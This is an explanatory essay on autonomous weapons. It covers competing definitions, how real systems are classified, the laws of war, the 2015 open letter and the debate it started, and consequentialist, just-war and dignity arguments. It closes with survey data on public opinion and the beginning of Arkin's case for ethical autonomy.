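# Autonomous weapons and whether research on them can be called beneficial

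## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what does research on one involve?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human approval. Campaigners and journalists often call such weapons "killer robots", though those in service are mostly guns on warships, systems that protect armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets, and munitions that circle above a battlefield until they detect a target. One Israeli circling munition dates from the early 1990s and runs on ordinary software. Armies now want to use autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place, and they are starting to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help find targets.

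Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. They disagree partly about the consequences of using them. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the rules of armed conflict, warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) of harm to civilians and soldiers, escalation, and a loss of human judgement over life and death. Governments also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, which makes it hard to say whether research on them is beneficial. Some of that research goes into weapons that a person still aims, or into software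 that doesn't fire weapons.

### Two definitions

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal. Software or a simple trigger compares the measurement with a target profile, which is the stored set of sensor features that the weapon treats as a target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon attacks. The user therefore chooses a kind of target but does not know which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC used almost the same wording in its position of May 2021, and its *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives lay readers the same explanation. The definition does not require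 AI, so it includes landmines.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to attack it. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means an operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. They still count as autonomous because they will attack if the operator does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still, without help, track and rank targets, time the shot, or steer itself to the target over the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance.

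The classification therefore depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A missile sent at the tanks on a certain road is semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of that model in the district is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the wording leaves open. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether a person could still be said to have selected them.

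The two definitions agree about most weapons but differ on mines, which the ICRC treats as rudimentary autonomous weapons and the Department excludes from its directive. The US wording also creates a difficulty, because it classes a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select its targets but as semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only targets they have selected. According to Just Security, some weapons are now technically able to carry out a whole attack and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

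The 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator", and the 2023 version dropped the word "human". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted this, but also noted that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

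### Where real weapons fall

Specialists often describe the human role in an attack in terms of a decision loop. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out. A person is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while they watch and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the US categories, with semi-autonomous weapons as "in", supervised ones as "on" and the remaining autonomous weapons as "out". The match is loose because "in the loop" refers to approving an attack, while "semi-autonomous" refers to selecting a target, but it works for common cases.

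| System | What a person decides | ICRC definition | US directive | Person's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Each target and each shot | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | In the loop |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The target | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it | Autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop |
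| Loitering anti-radar munition | The area and the types of radar | Autonomous | Autonomous | Out of the loop |
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Autonomous | Outside the directive | Out of the loop |
| Target-recommendation software | Whether to act on each proposal | Outside the definition | Not a weapon by itself | In the loop |

The remotely piloted drone is the clearest example of a person in the loop. The Turkish broadcaster Anews used it in November 2026 to show that not every military drone is an autonomous weapon, because the operator may make every decision about targets and force.

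Terminal guidance alone does not make a weapon autonomous. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives onto its target and destroys itself), could pursue a selected target after the data link had failed, but a person flew them until the final dive. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, came closer to being autonomous. Operators still picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal, and Just Security reports that they could also identify and rank targets using onboard computer vision.

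A ship's close-in gun counts as an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode. It detects, selects and fires on missiles and other projectiles that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for a sailor to approve every shot, though the sailor can suspend it. The standard example of a weapon with people out of the loop is the Harpy, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, describes how it works in autonomous mode. The drone circles over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for a radio emission that matches its library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks. The manufacturer acknowledges that the Harpy is an autonomous weapon.

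Target-recommendation software, a kind of decision-support system, is harder to classify. It proposes or ranks targets for people but does not fire, so the ICRC leaves it out of its definition, and the US directive covers it only as part of a weapon. These limits apply even if the officer who receives the list approves every target without much thought, which is a weakness of defining autonomy weapon by weapon. According to Just Security, the war in Iran shows that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, and in future the autonomy may lie more in a network of connected machines than in any one of them.

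### Why governments have not agreed on a definition

*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* observes that the 2012 US definition has been widely used in the international debate, and the ICRC says that several states share its understanding. Governments have not adopted either as an agreed text. They negotiate about the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026, the members gave their expert group two more years.

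Autonomous weapons are hard to define partly because the same machine can be autonomous or not depending on how an army uses it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator must make the final call. The Altius would therefore count as an autonomous weapon under a definition based on what it can do, but not under one based on how it is used.

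Outside observers also find it hard to establish how autonomously a weapon operates in practice. A 2021 UN report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, being used in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs the drone's strike missions. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can find and attack targets without an operator. Intelligence about an enemy's weapon is weak evidence, and neither case is strong proof of what autonomous weapons now do.

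Inconsistent vocabulary also makes autonomous weapons harder to define. CSIS says that American officials who call a weapon "AI-enabled" almost always mean that it uses machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from training data, while Russian manufacturers routinely use "AI" for automated systems without machine learning. The stakes probably matter more than the vocabulary, because arguments about the definition are largely arguments about who would have to give up which weapons. Dozens of armed forces already use missile defences that meet the functional definitions. A treaty covering every weapon that meets those definitions would apply to systems they already have, while one limited to machines without any human supervision would miss most of the autonomous weapons now in service.

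### The rules that already apply

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern how armed conflict may be fought and include the Geneva Conventions. Users of autonomous weapons must follow them, like everyone else who fights. The ICRC sets out four rules that matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Warships, tanks and military radars qualify by their nature. A hotel qualifies only while troops are staying in it, and a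 civilian lorry only while it carries soldiers. This difference matters for a weapon that identifies targets from a stored profile, because the lorry looks the same whether it carries soldiers or civilians.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee beforehand, including indirect effects such as those of damage to a city's infrastructure. It has no numerical threshold.

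These judgements come with practical duties, known as precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty continues after the order to attack, so it is hard to fulfil with a weapon that nobody can recall.

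Finally, nobody may attack people who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering, and nobody may fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. Such people can be hard to recognise. States disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC says that a soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender and one who is about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings.

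With an autonomous weapon, a person has to make all of these judgements before the target is known. In the ICRC's reading, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so the commander must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Views differ on when an attack begins, and states disagree about how far existing law already limits these weapons. But whichever view is taken, a commander will generally know less in advance if the weapon runs for longer, covers a wider area or operates among more civilians.

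### The kinds of research

Research on autonomous weapons includes different kinds of work, some more closely tied than others to taking the decision to attack away from a person. A conclusion about one kind may not apply to another.

Perception and target recognition is the area of research closest to that decision. Its purpose is to let a machine detect, classify and follow objects through smoke, darkness or camouflage. The same recognition software can put a box around a tank on an operator's screen or trigger a strike on the tank, and the research does not determine how the software is used. Better perception could also help a weapon hold fire when something is not a target. The ICRC doubts that this improvement will be enough when the targets are people, because whether a person is protected can depend on their intention and can change within seconds.

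Navigation research helps machines get to the right place, and swarming research lets many of them move and act together. Navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous under either definition. CSIS cites a Pentagon official who wanted AI to "optimize flight characteristics" of hypersonic missiles, which does not affect who selects the target. Swarming is more troubling because it lets one operator command many weapons, leaving less attention for each attack. Complex swarms may also behave in ways that nobody programmed, and the ICRC notes that users could then predict their effects only as probabilities. Demand for both is rising. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, as part of a shift towards cheaper weapons in larger numbers, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report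 in The Straits Times. The report cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

Defence against drones and missiles uses much of the same technology for a narrower purpose. The targets are usually objects rather than people, the engagement is short, and the weapon protects a known ship, vehicle or base. For those reasons, the US directive exempts many supervised defences from its extra senior review. Much of the current effort goes into fielding such systems quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo of 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. Even in defensive use, an interceptor can misidentify an aircraft or drop debris on a town.

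Researchers in testing and verification study whether a weapon will do what its users expect, including when an enemy jams it, deceives it or feeds it false signals. Such interference makes war harder on these systems than any trial range. When a weapon uses machine learning, developers retrain the software as conditions change, and each retraining may alter what the weapon recognises, so somebody has to decide when an old test result no longer counts. The ICRC holds that a weapon is already unlawful if its users cannot understand, predict and explain its effects. Testing can therefore expose a weapon that no army should field, but it is also how a new weapon is approved for use.

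General AI research develops image recognition, planning software and language models for civilian purposes, and armies adopt the results. In June 2026, President Trump directed the US armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff. Just Security finds it unclear where such systems would fall in the US categories. A developer may still try to set limits on military use. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A researcher who has published a method for anyone to use has no contract through which to set such limits.

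## What would it take for this research to count as beneficial?

A researcher who cannot control what an army does with a published method can still ask whether the work is likely to do more good than harm. AI researchers often discuss this question under the heading of "beneficial" AI. One influential source is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from the Beneficial AI 2017 conference. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the list. The first principle is that AI research should aim at "beneficial intelligence" rather than "undirected intelligence". The fourteenth is that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible, and the eighteenth is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided".

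The list does not define "beneficial", and someone who works on autonomous weapons could sign it in good faith. The eighteenth principle is to avoid an arms race, and a team that improves a warship's defences or tests a weapon's reliability may think it is not taking part in one. The sixteenth is that humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems, and an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon has arguably done so. An opponent could answer with the eleventh, which requires AI systems to be compatible with human dignity. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counts "beneficial AI" among the good-will slogans from governments and industry, and doubts that slogans are what policy needs. This criticism seems fair to the first principle, but less fair to the eighteenth, which at least names something to avoid. Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race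 Inevitable?*, explains the worry behind the eighteenth by comparing it to the Cold War, when the United States and Russia at one point held more than 70,000 nuclear weapons between them.

### The 2015 open letter

The Future of Life Institute had published a fuller argument two years earlier in its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which researchers presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires that July. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped launch the letter, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it.

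The signatories expected armies to be able to deploy autonomous weapons within years rather than decades, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet certain criteria and kill them. They mention a familiar argument for these weapons, that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties, and a familiar one against, that it makes going to war easier. They think the key question is whether a global arms race begins, so they don't try to settle which argument weighs more.

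In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers argue that if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race is virtually inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't need expensive or scarce raw materials, so all the significant military powers could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories consider such weapons ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a chosen ethnic group. They conclude that a military AI arms race "would not be beneficial for humanity" and ask for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control means that people must understand, direct and be able to limit a weapon's use of force, though governments and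 scholars dispute exactly what it requires.

The letter also appeals to the profession. Most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and they have broadly supported the treaties against them. The signatories say most AI researchers feel the same way about AI weapons, and they fear that colleagues who build them could provoke a public backlash against the whole field.

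This argument applies even if the weapons are perfectly accurate, because accuracy would make a quadcopter more useful to an assassin. It depends on predictions about how governments, manufacturers and smugglers will behave, which are much harder to check than the claim about feasibility. Russell recalls that arms-control campaigners in 2015 still expected the weapons to take 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", which turned out to be closer.

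The signatories also did not pass judgment on research. A race can be bad for humanity even if a particular project within it does some good, and the ban they asked for would not cover defensive systems. Their conclusion applies to a project only if the project would help to start the race or speed it up. That is easier to believe of a cheap quadcopter that hunts people than of software that stops a ship's gun from firing.

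### Ackerman's objection and the reply

Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, objected within days. He had already opposed a ban in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, when Human Rights Watch first called for one. His article against the letter mainly addressed whether a ban could work and whether it would be desirable.

He argued that a ban would not stop people who wanted to build the weapons. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* took up this point with some enthusiasm. If armed robots will be built anyway, the sensible course is to make them behave ethically.

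The second part, which Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reproduces at length, is about casualties. Ackerman thought the signatories assumed that armed robots are more likely than armed humans to cause unintended death and destruction. He expected the opposite to be true, perhaps very soon. Soldiers follow rules of engagement, which are orders about when they may use force, and he thought a robot could check many of the conditions with existing sensors, such as whether the target has a weapon, is pointing it at the robot or has fired it, and whether the robot has been hit. He compared such a robot to a self-driving car, which is worth using if it is 5% more likely than you are to keep you safe, even though it will sometimes crash. If armed robots could reduce casualties in the same way, he asked, aren't we obliged to develop them? He replied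 to the complaint that robots make killing easier by saying that this has been true of weapons since somebody first threw a rock, and that the fault lies with the people who use them.

The checks he listed suit a robot that fires only after someone shoots at it. They are less useful for most of what armies do, since soldiers may lawfully attack an enemy convoy that isn't aiming at anybody, and a man holding a rifle may be a civilian guarding his farm. The comparison with cars also depends on how the weapons are used. A safer car saves lives if people make roughly the same journeys as before, but nobody knows whether an army with better weapons would carry out the same attacks.

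This was one of the main points in the reply that Russell wrote in the same magazine with the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Toby Walsh. They argued that Ackerman had assumed robots would fight at the same times and places, and against the same people, as soldiers would have. They likened this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears. They also thought that supporters of ethical robots were inconsistent. These supporters believe that the trained soldiers of law-abiding states break the rules often enough for machines to do better, yet they seem to trust dictators and terrorists to keep their machines within those rules.

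The signatories had already cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as precedents for a ban. Ackerman is right that a treaty won't stop a determined person with a workshop, but the danger described in the letter comes from mass production, and factories are easier to regulate than workshops. Gizmodo added that Ackerman had not addressed the phrase "beyond meaningful human control", and so had defended weapons that the signatories were not asking to ban. Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology interviewed by Gizmodo, rejected Ackerman's claim that the fault always lies with the user. He thought nobody can use nuclear weapons morally because they are indiscriminate by nature. He wasn't sure that this is true of autonomous weapons, and he found it hard to imagine how a ban could come about.

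Ackerman asked whether a robot would do better than a soldier in a given fight. Someone can answer yes and still agree with the letter, because Russell, Tegmark and Walsh were asking what the world would be like once many people owned such robots.

### Beneficial to whom, and compared with what?

The same weapon can help some people and harm others. An army protects its soldiers by sending machines instead, which is the benefit the signatories conceded. Civilians near the fighting gain only if the machines harm fewer of them. Enemy soldiers gain very little, unless the machines are better at accepting surrender. People far from any battlefield could lose a great deal if the weapons spread, particularly those whose government wants to use force against them, because a machine would not turn on a leader who ordered it to fire on them. Human Rights Watch observed in a 2016 report with Harvard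 Law School's human rights clinic that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people.

The fourteenth Asilomar principle, that AI should benefit as many people as possible, is hard to reconcile with any weapon, since a weapon is meant to give one group power over another. If "beneficial" required a gain for everybody, no military research would qualify, and probably no police research either. A more reasonable test is whether the gains to some justify the losses to others, which requires identifying who loses.

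Anyone who calls this research beneficial also has to say what would happen without it. Ackerman compared armed robots with armed soldiers, and robots may compare well with frightened and exhausted people. But Human Rights Watch points out that semi-autonomous weapons can track targets with comparable technology and also keep soldiers out of danger, while a person still decides whether to fire. Compared with those weapons, fully autonomous ones lose much of their supposed benefit. Their remaining advantages are mainly that they can act faster than an operator, keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, and attack in larger numbers than operators could direct. The case for autonomy, as opposed to better sensors or drones, has to rest on these advantages.

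The research can also be compared with a situation where an enemy has autonomous weapons and you do not. Governments care most about this comparison, and it makes research look attractive even to people who would prefer that nobody had the weapons. But the same reasoning applies to both sides. Each may be safer with the weapons than without them, given what the other is doing, and both may still be worse off than if neither had started. A project can therefore benefit the country that pays for it and contribute to the race that the signatories opposed.

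Unlike a finished weapon, research begins without anyone knowing what it will produce, and some writers treat this as a reason to continue it. The New Republic's *Armed Robots* argues that it would be morally wrong not to seek whatever reduction automation can bring in the harms of war, and "especially pernicious" to ban the research before anyone knows what it might offer. Ron Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, takes a milder position in Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015). He is "not averse to a ban", but he wants research to continue for now because the machines might reduce civilian casualties and property damage.

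Research on autonomous weapons can show whether they are a good idea, but it also produces the means to build them, which weakens the argument that it is beneficial. An army may find the results useful even if they are disappointing for humanity in general. Research into how often a recognition system mistakes a civilian for a soldier mostly helps us judge whether the weapons should be used. Research into making an armed quadcopter cheaper mainly helps people build more of them, and it is hard to see what humanitarian question it would answer.

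### Per attack or in total

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks in a war and 100 of them, or 10%, are wrongful, meaning they strike people or things the army had no right to strike. The army then buys an autonomous weapon that halves that rate to 5%, but the weapon is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often. Of its 3,000 attacks, 150 are wrongful. The number of wrongful attacks has risen by half, even though each attack is half as likely to be wrongful.

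The total number of mistaken attacks is the number of attacks multiplied by the error rate, so halving the rate reduces the total only if the number of attacks less than doubles. If the number of attacks tripled, an error rate of 10% would have to fall below about 3.3% for the weapon to do any good by this measure.

The reason for the 2,000 extra attacks also matters. In the example, they happen because they are cheap. But suppose the war was escalating anyway, and the army would have carried out all 3,000 attacks with its older weapons. With their 10% error rate, those weapons would have produced 300 wrongful attacks, so the new weapon has prevented 150. Testing the weapon could not distinguish between these two cases, because its error rate is the same in both and they differ only in what the army would have done without it.

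There are some reasons to expect autonomous weapons to lead to more attacks. Müller notes that technologies always make some uses easier and therefore more frequent, and this seems especially likely for a weapon whose main attractions include its low price and not needing an operator. Russell writes that the American and British claim that automated targeting protects civilians implies that armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If other parties use them, or use them more often, against different targets or in less clear-cut settings, civilian casualties "could be far greater" even if the targeting is excellent. He now thinks both sides of the debate paid too much attention to accuracy.

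Human Rights Watch compares autonomous weapons to cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Armies later used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history shows that the best lawful use of a weapon is a poor guide to its typical use. However, one precedent does not prove much about a different technology, and cluster munitions are inaccurate in a way that a good autonomous weapon need not be.

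On the other hand, cheap and precise weapons sometimes replace crude ones. If a small drone destroys a gun position that an army would otherwise have shelled for an hour, the people living nearby are better off. Counting attacks also treats a strike that kills one bystander the same as one that kills forty, so the totals in the example are only a rough measure of harm. Even so, greater accuracy alone does not show a benefit. Anyone claiming a benefit needs evidence about error rates, which is hard to obtain, and an argument about how many attacks there will be and what they will replace.

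### Helping a lawful defence

Counting wrongful attacks leaves out what the other attacks achieve. In the first version of the example, the number of lawful attacks rises from 900 to 2,850. If those attacks help drive out an invader, the people of the invaded country benefit.

In just-war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, defence against aggression is a just cause. On this view, a weapon that helps a country defend itself by lawful means does good even if it doesn't reduce the number of deaths. If only deaths mattered, an invaded country should often surrender at once. Few people accept that, so few can consistently say that military research is beneficial only when it reduces casualties.

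Russell accepts part of this case, although he is one of the best-known advocates of a ban. He writes that scientists have "some obligation" to help people who are willing to die to protect them, and he thinks some military uses of AI could be beneficial, such as better detection of surprise attacks. He objects to weapons that choose people to kill, so he doesn't object to missile defences, which target missiles. The obligation he describes is a reason to do useful defence research, but a scientist can meet it without working on autonomous weapons.

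The philosopher Erich Riesen (2022) draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that remotely piloted drones already protect soldiers from being shot, but their operators still have to kill, and may suffer psychologically and morally for it. Autonomous weapons would spare them that too. A machine can also take risks that no commander would ask of a soldier, so it might one day capture or disable enemies whom a soldier would have to kill. Riesen limits his argument to weapons that reliably follow the laws of war and are used by a side that is justified in fighting. The first benefit is disputable, since people who are spared the burden of killing may also lose a reason to hesitate.

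Ukraine is the obvious present case. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as a source of tactical advantage in its defence against Russia. An engineer who helps Ukrainian forces hit an invading column after jamming has cut the radio link can reasonably claim to be doing good. But Russia is fielding similar weapons, and a published method for finding vehicles in a drone's video works equally well for the invader. The just-war argument is therefore strongest for work that meets a particular defender's specific need, and weakest for general research, whose future users nobody can name. Even in the strongest case, if a semi-autonomous drone with terminal guidance, whose operator picks the target before the link fails, would stop the column just as well, the needs of defence are a reason to build that drone rather than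 a fully autonomous one.

### Can any outcome justify the delegation?

The arguments so far depend on consequences, but some critics hold that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong even if the consequences are good. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took this view in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Human Rights Watch quotes him as writing that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power over human life and death. He called the question of whether the weapons are morally unacceptable an "overriding consideration", which no level of technical competence could outweigh.

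The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody may delegate the authority to use lethal force to an automated process, because a person has a duty to consider the decision before taking a life. The ICRC accepts a version of this for weapons that target people, and since 2021 has asked governments to prohibit them. Human Rights Watch argues that letting a machine decide whom to kill fails to respect the victim's dignity, because the machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means.

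The argument from dignity is different from another that the same critics often make, which is that soldiers feel compassion and machines do not. Compassion matters largely because it sometimes stops people from killing. If a machine killed fewer people than soldiers do, the argument from compassion would be much weaker, but the argument from dignity would be just as strong.

The usual reply to the dignity objection is that ordinary weapons are no better. Being killed by an artillery shell or a landmine is no more dignified, and the gunner may be 20 kilometres away and never learn who died. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) doubts that being killed by an autonomous weapon violates a victim's dignity any more than being killed by a conventional one, and thinks that critics have stretched the concept too far. Amanda Sharkey (2019), although critical of autonomous weapons, also finds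 dignity a weak basis for a campaign against them. She prefers to rely on the difficulty of obeying the laws of war and keeping human control. Riesen argues that objections of this type misdescribe how modern armies already use technology.

The reply works against the simplest version of the argument. If respect for dignity required the weapon itself to understand the value of life, no weapon ever made would meet the standard. Requiring the attacker to think about each victim individually would also rule out artillery, which few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban. Heyns more carefully objected that delegation rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", and such deliberation is often not feasible during an artillery barrage.

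A shell still differs from a weapon that selects people. Whoever fires a shell has decided that people may die in a particular place at a particular time, and the shell does not sort through the people there. An autonomous weapon with a target profile for human beings does, and it kills those who match. A defender of the dignity argument can say that this sorting is what makes the weapon wrong, because software determines whether a particular person lives and no human being has considered that person or even that group. Mines are a weaker example than shells for critics of the argument. A mine also kills whoever sets it off, and most states have renounced anti-personnel mines. They did so mainly because of the number of civilians mines kill and maim, but someone who also objects to mines in principle can condemn both mines and autonomous weapons that select people.

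In this narrower form, the dignity argument applies to weapons that choose people as targets. It gives little reason to object to a gun that shoots down rockets or a torpedo that searches for submarines by sound, although the torpedo is a less clear case because submarines carry people. Research on such systems could meet the dignity test but still fail a different one.

A small change to the invented example shows the drawback of treating the principle as absolute. Suppose that the number of attacks stays at 1,000 and the weapon cuts wrongful attacks from 100 to 50. Somebody who agrees with Heyns that nothing can outweigh the objection must prefer 100 wrongful attacks to 50. This is not absurd, since many people think that a government should not torture prisoners even to save lives. But the families of the additional victims could fairly ask whose dignity the rule had protected. Treating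 dignity as one serious consideration among others avoids this result and makes the evidence about outcomes relevant again.

### What people in nine countries think

People other than philosophers and campaigners also object in principle. Russell's essay quotes General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether "we take a human life". Earlier polls also found majorities against the weapons. Human Rights Watch cites a 2013 survey in which 68% of Americans who had a view were opposed, as were 73% of active-duty military personnel.

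Jungherr and colleagues measured the objection in more detail. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for them, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. The average of the three ratings measures opposition in principle. Respondents also rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The most autonomous was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

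| Country | Opposition in principle (1–7) | Rating of the autonomous defence system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 5.82 | 4.65 |
| Germany | 5.79 | 4.15 |
| Spain | 5.77 | 4.87 |
| United Kingdom | 5.70 | 3.89 |
| Finland | 5.57 | 4.22 |
| France | 5.57 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.44 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.37 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.08 | 4.98 |

Opposition in principle was well above the midpoint of 4 in every country. The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain. Many people apparently agreed that such weapons are morally unacceptable but still rated one of them as fairly appropriate.

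The wording probably explains some of this. The question described a defensive system, and the researchers expect that an offensive one would have met more resistance. The word "units" may also have made respondents think of vehicles rather than people. Agreeing with any of the three statements of principle counts as opposing autonomous weapons, so respondents who tend to agree with survey statements would look like opponents. People may also hold the principle sincerely but make exceptions when they imagine their own country under attack.

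Opposition in principle barely predicted how people rated the six uses taken together, which included analysing satellite images and recommending evacuation routes. It better predicted their ratings of the autonomous defence system. Respondents whose opposition was one standard deviation stronger, roughly the gap between an average respondent and a fairly committed one, rated that system 0.17 points lower, other things being equal. Those whose belief that AI benefits society was stronger by a similar amount rated it 0.74 points higher. The researchers had not planned the analysis of this single use in advance, and a survey taken at one time cannot show what causes what. Still, people seem to judge even this weapon largely by what they think of AI in general.

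Such figures cannot show whether the principle is right or wrong. They have some bearing on the law, because the Martens Clause in the laws of war refers to "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners for a ban cite opinion polls for that reason, but the 2026 results give them only qualified support. The averages in the table probably overstate acceptance slightly, because they include only people who gave an answer, and opponents in principle were more likely than others to leave all six uses unrated. In France, more than a quarter of respondents said they could not assess any of the six. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have had more reason than most to form a view.

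## Would autonomous weapons spare civilians and soldiers?

People who defend autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds usually start from how badly soldiers can behave. Ron Arkin, the roboticist who wanted research to continue before anyone decided on a ban, developed this into a full argument. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects a machine to behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and thinks that would be enough to save civilian lives.

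### Fear, anger and the ethical governor

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking somebody when it wasn't necessary. About 17% thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops who were very angry were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

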